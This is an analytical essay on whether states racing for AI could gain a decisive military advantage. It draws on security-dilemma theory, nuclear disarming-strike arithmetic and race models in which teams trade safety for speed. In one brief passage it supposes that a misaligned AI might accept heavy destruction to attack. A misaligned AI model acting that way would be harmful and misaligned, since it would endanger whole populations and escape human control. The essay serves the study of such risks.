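# Every Nation for Itself: The Race for Decisive Military Technology and Whether Rivals Would Accept a Winner

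## Why states without a common authority race for military advantage

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons, or the technology behind them, in response to one another. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Many American politicians and company executives now describe artificial intelligence as a similar race with China. Why do governments enter races that may leave all of them less safe? And if one state won, would the others accept its dominance?

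Discussion of the AI race mostly concerns two goals, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would far exceed that, though since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A few scholars maintain that AGI has already arrived, while superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility. Some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all the others, including by disarming them. The lasting result would be military hegemony, the standing dominance of one state over the rest.

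### Self-help and the security dilemma

Political scientists trace arms races to what they call anarchy, the absence of any government above states. A state that fears a neighbour has no police to call, so it must rely on its own strength and whatever allies it can find, a condition scholars call self-help. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, held that even nuclear weapons, which changed how some states provide for their security, left the system anarchic.

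In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the German-born political scientist John Herz argued that groups living side by side without a higher authority fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. The desire for safety is enough to start this cycle, even if no group is an aggressor.

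Robert Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. This is rare inside a country, where someone can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. But Britain before the First World War needed a fleet to keep its sea lanes open, and any fleet that could do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did aim its fleet at Britain, but the British overlooked that German colonies and trade had long been vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

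### Jervis's four cases

The security dilemma varies in severity. Jervis traced much of the variation to whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. This depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 cents is enough. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state responds with $60 million, the rival responds to that with $36 million, and the race dies out. If it takes $1.20 instead, the responses are $120 million and then $144 million, and spending keeps growing. The advantage also depends on timing. If the side that strikes first does better than the side that waits, a crisis can become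 a war that neither government wanted.

When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a state can buy defensive weapons to protect itself without making others less safe, and a state preparing to attack reveals its intentions by what it buys. Diplomats between the world wars worked at length to draw this distinction and mostly failed; the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis concedes that many weapons can't be classified this way but thinks some can, including forts, fixed guns and Russia's broad railway gauge, which would have made it harder to supply an attack by Russia or against it.

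| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety behave like aggressors. Nearest example: Europe before 1914. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and states that want only safety may find compatible policies. Nearest to most periods of history. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. A build-up gives warning. Hypothetical example: both sides rely on missile submarines, and both can hunt them down. | Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that neither can hunt down. |

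Early twentieth-century Europe belongs in two of these boxes, because leaders' beliefs about a weapon can matter more than its actual effects. Its technology made it doubly stable. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that France and Germany could each have secured themselves with strong defences. But Bismarck's quick victories a generation earlier had persuaded most leaders that attack would win, so they built arms, formed alliances and mobilised as expected in the doubly dangerous case.

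Nobody can protect a city against a full-scale nuclear attack, but Jervis treats this situation as equivalent to an advantage for the defence if each side has a secure second strike. A state has one if it could still retaliate after an attack designed to destroy its weapons. By this logic, a shield over a state's own cities counts as an offensive weapon, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to overturn the existing order.

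### Where AI falls

AI belongs in the row where offensive and defensive arms look alike. Jervis's defensive weapons can be recognized by physical traits such as immobility or short range, which software lacks. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes military AI as computer programs that engineers integrate into sensors, data management and command systems. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), advanced AI is, with some notable exceptions, not inherently offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in code helps a defender repair them and an intruder exploit them.

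A case from 2026 shows how little an outsider can infer about a rival's intentions from the systems it builds. OODA Loop's trade-press article *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities autonomously. The Chinese firm 360 Security Technology then revealed two systems together: Tulongfeng, which observers saw as China's answer to Mythos, and Yitianzhen, which automates cyber defence. An American analyst would expect to see both products whether China meant to attack or only to protect itself.

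Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is hard to limit by treaty in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, but AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that a state could verify limits only by opening its military and economic secrets to inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Jervis suggested that when weapons look alike, a state can judge a rival by how much it spends. Spending is also a weaker clue when private firms do much of it for commercial reasons.

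The evidence on whether AI favours attack differs by field. In cyber security, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that offence has the advantage because an attacker needs only one weakness, a defender must secure everything, and many organisations struggle with even basic precautions. But the balance depends on how much each side must invest, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders must actually make that investment. Many of the largest American technology companies do, so the danger falls mainly on organisations that lag behind. Biology looks worse, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which attackers already have the advantage and AI may widen it, and warns that defensive research can itself speed up offensive capability.

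Breaking into a hospital's computers does not conquer a country, so none of this is quite what Jervis meant by taking territory. On the nuclear balance, which matters most between great powers, the political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that AGI will allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. If he is right, the United States and China are in the milder of Jervis's two cases in which offensive and defensive arms look alike. That is limited comfort, because Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. Europe in 1914 supports his point.

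### How the race builds, and where it can stop

The race starts with a technology that leaders think may shift power. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, is confident that AI will profoundly change what determines military strength. Leaders have more to fear if an early lead might compound, with AI speeding up the development of better AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building verifiable limits into AI hardware, describes the resulting temptation to stop a rival before its feedback loop begins, or to take risks in a rush to start one's own. Leaders who doubt that AI will have these effects feel no such pressure, and Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

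States also race because they are uncertain about their rivals. Even a government that trusts its counterpart today cannot know who will hold office there in ten years, and no leader can bind a successor. AI adds uncertainty about capability, because nobody can count it the way they count missiles. Jervis recommends inspection, which eases immediate worries and gives warning, and dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single act of cheating does little harm. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that the ambiguous years before AGI are the dangerous ones, and that a faster, more transparent race might shorten them. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes companies cut corners on safety. His objection seems stronger, since competitors in a hurry have little reason to be transparent.

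Uncertainty about a rival's plans then leads states to pursue military advantage unilaterally. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but not if neither did. How far such reasoning holds depends on whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or a trust game, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. It also depends on how much a state can lose without catastrophe, since a state with a wide margin of safety can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the country would remain safe even if the Soviets took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

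The rival becomes alarmed, and the first state usually fails to see why. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO alliance. Anyone who reasons this way will take a rival's protest as proof that it is planning aggression. By the 1970s, however, most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might genuinely fear an American attack, Jervis notes. Herbert Butterfield, a British historian who reached nearly the same concept as Herz at the same time, saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008). Assurances that do not depend on goodwill may be more likely to work. The hardware paper proposes that states guarantee that their AI work will not undermine one another's nuclear deterrents. Vaynman and Volpe want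 leading states and companies to mark military systems with distinct hardware or watermarks, so that AI arms would no longer look alike.

Without some such brake, alarm leads states to pursue military advantage faster or, in the worst case, to start a preventive war, fought now because they expect the rival to be stronger later. Scholars call this loop the spiral model, a term that the 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* attributes to Jervis. The United States and China may not be in such a loop. The two 360 systems look like a reaction, but only in one field, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

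### Three motives that look alike

The argument so far has assumed that states want only to be safe. A state may also race because its leaders want to dominate, or because powerful people at home profit from the race. These motives are hard to tell apart, because states with any of them build the same laboratories and make similar speeches. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could come from a frightened government or an ambitious one. Jervis discussed this problem in relation to Germany in 1914. Historians have long argued over whether Germany sought world power or was trying to strengthen a weak position. He found the question somewhat misleading because, once leaders believe that attacking is advantageous, war looks like the best route to either goal.

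Domestic interest is easier to miss because it is expressed in the same terms as the other two. Jervis mentions that a military-industrial complex can put pressure on an otherwise content government. AI companies have a commercial stake in how officials see the contest. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops AI, has stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. He may well believe this, and Meta would benefit from such measures whether or not he does.

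The motives matter because each needs a different response. Reassurance can calm a government that is afraid, but it can be disastrous when offered to one bent on conquest. Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Neither reassurance nor deterrence does much about a domestic lobby, which responds to contracts and regulation. The best test of a state's motive would be to see what it does when its rival verifiably slows down, but AI's dead zone makes that test hard to run.

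The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, holds that China is investing in military technology for aims fundamentally opposed to American ones, including an invasion of Taiwan, and that the security dilemma is therefore the wrong explanation. The question of motive also bears on whether rivals would accept a winner. In a 1942 passage reproduced in Akarinohon's online encyclopedia entry *John H. Herz*, Herz argued that competition for power ends either in one unit's predominance or in a balance that lets all of them survive. The 2026 US National Defense Strategy expresses hope for a peace on terms favourable to Americans that China can also "accept and live under". NIPP calls this claim baseless and adds that Washington cannot decide for China whether there will be such a peace.

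## What a decisive military advantage would have to achieve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage large enough to dominate the whole world. A state can have the world's strongest army and still fall well short of this. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Washington has limited leverage over anything Moscow cares about deeply, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

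Any useful definition therefore has to account for nuclear weapons. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable the nuclear arsenals of all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The United States would not meet this standard if it could disarm China but not Russia, because Russia could still destroy American cities.

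### Dominance without disarming the rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two military advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. This dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, from devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or from next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will.

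Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition, for reasons that James Fearon sets out in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that before 1945 a state usually had to defeat an army before it could devastate the population behind it, and that nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares past great-power wars to wrestling matches, decided by size, strength and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

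An AI-built advantage in conventional arms would still be useful. Fearon expects that the first states to exploit it could seize or hold territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not regard as vital, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A patient state might accumulate such gains. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading state that extracts one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear reply, while deniable attacks on the rival's industry widen the gap. The essay concedes that nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear reply. A leader might tolerate great harm without escalating, or react violently to a minor provocation that touches personal honour. A state that wanted lasting dominance could not rely on such guesses, so it would have to deal with the rival's nuclear weapons.

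### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

The United States protects its second strike by spreading its weapons among missile silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move around the country. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could undermine such a force by destroying all of it in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by building missile defences good enough to make retaliation harmless.

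The attacker would have little time. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as their sensors detect an attack. An attacker would have to prevent this. Its leaders would also have to be willing to kill on an enormous scale. Cold War planners expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country.

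Suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 200 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive. The chance that none survives is *p*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.9965 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
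| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A weapon that works 95 times in 100 would be excellent by ordinary military standards, but it would almost certainly fail to destroy all 200 launchers. An even chance of destroying them all requires a success probability of about 0.9965 per launcher. That probability has to cover finding the launcher, getting a weapon to it and detonating the weapon close enough. If each step works 99 times in 100, the chance of destroying a given launcher is only 0.97. About six launchers then survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is about 0.002.

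Even a leaky missile shield would help the attacker a great deal. Suppose a first strike has a 0.95 chance of destroying each launcher, each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the attacker's defences stop nine in ten of those warheads. The defences raise the chance that nothing gets through from 0.00004 to about 0.37. The essay on the second strike also argues, without giving numbers, that defences need only stop the warheads that survive a first strike. But the attacker would still have a nearly two-in-three chance of losing at least one city, assuming that each warhead that gets through hits a city.

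The weak point of all these figures is the assumption that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. The launchers may run the same software or wait for orders over the same radio link, and an attacker who found a flaw in either could stop all 200 at once. In the extreme case, the attack works against every launcher 95 times in 100 and against none the other five times. Each launcher still has a 0.95 chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still ten, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.00004 to 0.95.

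Shared flaws can hurt the attacker just as badly. If misses were independent, aiming two weapons at each launcher would raise the chance of destroying it from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the chance of destroying them all to about 0.6. But if the first weapon misses because the launcher has driven away, the second will miss for the same reason. One wrong assumption in the software that reads the satellite images could leave dozens of launchers untouched. The attacker would struggle to find such an error in advance, since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real adversary. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

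### Finding the weapons and stopping the rest

Submarines are the hardest targets because they move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks almost all radar. Searchers have to rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping increasingly drowns out. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy doubts that AI could find them well enough, even by combining sonar, magnetic sensors that pick up steel hulls, satellite radar that looks for faint wakes, and fleets of underwater drones. Winter-Levy's reasons are that the drones have little endurance and that many sensors would have to sit in waters the rival controls. The rival could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would deny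 the attacker a meaningful victory.

A disarming strike had better odds from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. Even then, sinking the submarines would have left the Soviet missiles on land. Missile trucks are easier to search for than submarines, but their crews can hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and a position that is a few minutes old may be useless.

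Missile defence is also hard to scale up. Interceptors that strike warheads in space can't tell them from decoys. Interceptors that strike a rocket as it climbs have an easier target but must be nearby, so a state would need to spread them in orbit around the whole planet and could use only the few within reach. According to the essay on the second strike, reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and a large salvo from a small area would overwhelm a much bigger system.

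Command networks look more vulnerable because they could contain a shared flaw, which the arithmetic leaves out. But they are highly redundant, with satellites, airborne command posts and long lines of succession, and some states may have systems that retaliate automatically. The essay concludes that an attack on command would probably give the attacker minutes or hours. That could still help, since the attacker would no longer have to destroy everything at once.

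Some analysts think the attacker's position has been improving even without advanced AI. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* points to precise long-range conventional missiles, better surveillance, advances in submarine detection and layered missile defences, which together threaten silos and mobile launchers even if one conventional missile can't fully destroy a silo. This is a reason to think that states must keep spending money to maintain a secure second strike.

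### The case that superintelligence could do it

Hendrycks and colleagues list ways in which AI might break nuclear deterrence. It might reveal submarines (a "transparent ocean"), pinpoint every mobile launcher, hide an attacker's intentions through elaborate deceptions, or provide a missile shield that removes the rival's ability to strike back. They add that some of the weapons may be impossible to foresee now. Their central claim is that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a nation that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They also think rivals would try to sabotage any such project, a dynamic they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

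They present the list as possibilities and do not estimate how likely any of them is. Other lists are similar. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that proposed "wonder weapons" typically involve a fully disarming cyberattack or a transparent battlefield, and that almost by definition we can't predict what such a weapon would be.

Pimpale offers more of a mechanism, arguing that disarming a nuclear rival has been impossible mostly because it costs too much, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford a dense constellation of radar satellites to find trucks and the wakes of submarines, laser satellites that can see submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.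 More precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates would cut first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The rival could build more launchers, but each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to defeat it.

This is the most concrete version of the case, but Pimpale's own numbers somewhat weaken it. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold cut in the interceptor's cost would only make the two equal. The balance shifts in his example because the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000.

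His evidence on costs comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and finance, legal and sales work another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for free, the companies would still have to pay for welding, assembly, materials and other expenses, so their costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. A tenfold saving would also need much cheaper components. Pimpale thinks this is realistic, because a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. He also expects larger savings in defence contracts, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs. He may be right, but two launch companies are limited evidence for the economics of an entire strategic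 arsenal.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If it could, no policy would protect anyone, and racing would make no sense because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He asks instead what a superintelligence would struggle to do. It could not predict which of two plans a general would choose if the general decided by a private coin toss, or reliably forecast the outcome of a one-off event with thousands of interacting parts, such as a disarming strike. Fearon doubts that any system could put a trustworthy probability on such a strike's success.

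Fearon also thinks the defender has cheap ways to make a disarming attack harder. It can build more decoys, isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. If submarines could be tracked throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A near-perfect missile shield would push rivals towards other ways of delivering bombs, such as smuggling them into a city in advance or releasing them from a ship near a port. Smugglers already move large volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike its airfields. Fearon concedes that a cyberattack could disable command systems for a time, but a state that wanted to remove its rival's weapons permanently would have to follow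 it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. He thinks only something close to mind control would defeat these measures, and only if one side used it before the other had it.

Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that some of the problems of combining sensor data for a first strike are computationally intractable, however good the computer. This may prove less than it seems to, because results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and an attacker would need to solve only the case it faced. The point about testing seems stronger, because even an attacker with perfect software would need thousands of sensors, missiles and warheads to work together the first time.

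The reply is weaker in assuming that states will have time to respond. Decoys, new submarines and hidden warheads protect states only if they notice the danger early enough to use them. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself faster than rivals can react, could change the calculation. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states may be able to restore the balance using the same technologies that upset it, though this helps only those that can get hold of them. The essay on the second strike judges that the United States would "probably not" be able to undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to strengthen its forces. Russia has a vast and varied arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so it might hold out for a long time and still decline into irrelevance, as the Soviet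 Union did. Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on others.

The standard of success also depends on the attacker. Fearon asks whether a strike could work with high confidence, which is the right test for a government that values its own cities. In the discussion below the essay, its author notes that an authoritarian government may accept more damage for long-term security, and that a misaligned AI might accept more still. Such an attacker would need a smaller lead before an attack looked worthwhile.

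On balance, Fearon has the stronger argument about China and Russia, provided that their forces are well prepared and the change takes years. But some of his countermeasures would be frightening to live with, especially bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that no one can redirect after launch. He acknowledges that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers, and he thinks nuclear war is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack.

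### How long a lead might last

The size of the current lead matters because so much depends on time. An April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief put the American lead in AI models at two to three months, down from more than a year. In February, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, which scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both American models were less than three months old, which fits the article's estimate. But benchmark scores are a rough guide, and a country that matches a rival's coding scores may still lag in the chips it needs to run its models at scale.

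Anthropic thinks the lead could grow. Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* describes two scenarios the company published for 2028. In the more favourable one, the United States and its allies tighten export controls, stop chip smuggling and end up one to two years ahead. In the other, China stays close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so its scenarios are partly an argument for them.

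Leads in software are also hard to keep. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release with open weights. Anyone can download and run these, so third countries can obtain much of the technology too. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* advises American planners to assume that China will follow their AI development closely and competently. However, a country that stole a model's weights would still need data centres and weapons factories.

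A lead of a few months might matter more in the future than it does now. Rendall and colleagues quote a projection by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers who study the effects of advanced AI, that a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI keeps scaling. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a two-year lead would equal twenty, the time that separated the bombers of 1945 from the missile submarines of the 1960s. According to the essay on the second strike, Washington would have been sorely tempted to strike first if the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In reality, each advance came slowly enough for the other side to adapt.

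But Fearon stresses that turning a design into a usable weapon takes production, engineering and military training, along with thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. The satellites Pimpale has in mind do not yet exist in the necessary numbers, and the first of the radar satellites that the United States is developing is due for launch in 2028. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, which the essay on the second strike calls generous. If the leader started a three-year project with a three-month lead in AI, its rival would have equally good AI for all but the first three months of construction. Satellites in orbit are also hard to hide, so the rival would know what the leader was building.

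This comparison would change if AI sped up construction as well as design. IAPS describes a leader that uses a large enough advantage in AI to interfere with its rival's AI development and build a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. It is still unclear whether AGI would bring self-reinforcing advantages, and that probably depends more on factories, energy and robots than on how capable the models are.

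CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, describes how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence from AGI. On its account, the first state to build AGI would not automatically become dominant, since it could fail to put the technology to use or lose influence in other ways. The Cipher Brief article goes further, arguing that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. That describes AI's progress so far, but it may not hold if AI begins to improve itself without much human help. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also warns that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage poses serious risks to the United States.

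### What AI can do now

Cyber operations are the area where current AI comes closest to providing a decisive military advantage. Anthropic's Mythos has identified software flaws that had long gone undetected, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats it as a sign of the growing stakes in the contest between the United States and China. Remler judges that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. He argues that policymakers should measure these systems' capabilities in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous whether or not an American one is better.

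These abilities fall far short of what disarming a state would require. Mythos's results concern software that researchers can obtain and examine. An attacker trying to silence a nuclear force would have to get into networks that are cut off from the internet, understand equipment it could not buy and test, and stay hidden until the chosen moment. It would then have to succeed against every command link and every type of launcher at once, and destroy the weapons before their owner restored control. Even Pimpale, who takes the danger more seriously than most, thinks hackers are unlikely to break into launch-on-warning systems outright. He thinks they could more plausibly confuse or delay the systems, or make operators trust them less.

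That more modest capability could still do harm. Fearon suspects that if both sides can penetrate each other's systems, each will doubt that it can carry out a complex operation, which might make war slightly less likely. But Rendall and colleagues worry that a state unaware that its systems are compromised could enter a confrontation believing it has a good chance of winning.

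## When racing is the rational choice

A government that doubts it could ever disarm its rivals may still race because it expects them to race. Whether this makes sense can be analyzed with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists look for stable outcomes, in which no player would do better by changing course alone. A race between two states can be stable for either of two reasons, and reassurance can end it in only one of those cases.

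### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Suppose building an arsenal costs a state 1, and a state that builds one when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B does not build | B builds |
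|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 1 instead of 0, and if B builds, A gets −1 instead of −2. The same is true for B, so both build and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

Now suppose both states have their weapons and must decide whether to fire them. Each has a secure second strike, so an attacker would suffer retaliation, but striking first would destroy some of the other side's missiles.

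| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A now does best to hold fire if B does, but loses less by striking if B is going to strike. In this trust game, peace and war are both stable, and both states prefer peace.

Reassurance can work in the trust game because A's only reason to strike is the fear that B will. With these numbers, A should hold fire if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a convincing promise from B would not restrain A, because A would gain 1 by building if B kept its word. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example through inspections and penalties that make a state lose more by cheating than it gains.

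Mutual racing is stable in both games, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching a race. The games differ in what each state would do if it were confident that the other had stopped.

### Trading safety for speed

With AI, a developer can also race a little harder by skipping some tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off, and most later work starts from its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The highest-scoring team wins, and its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise a disaster hits everyone.

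A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping a precaution rarely changes who wins.

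If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*), or zero if that figure is negative, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. When μ = 2, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) take every precaution and the risk is zero. With five bitter rivals the risk is 60 per cent, and halving their enmity reduces it to 20 per cent.

The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness endangers it only if it wins. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with five teams each expects to win only one time in five, so it risks less by being careless.

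More surprisingly, the risk for the two bitter rivals with μ = 2 rises as they learn more about capabilities. It is zero when neither knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever a competitor is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team wins.

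Both findings have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little. When teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. The safest case sounds artificial, since real teams know their budgets and staff. Armstrong and colleagues reply that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That was a fair description in 2013 but fits today's leading developers less well.

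Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete and the stronger one is only more likely to win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution improves a state's chances by more.

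Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on decisiveness. If two states learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to gamble and both can be careful. If they find that they are nearly even, they may cut corners drastically. A decisiveness of 0 means that luck alone determines the winner. In one simulation (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), openness is safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

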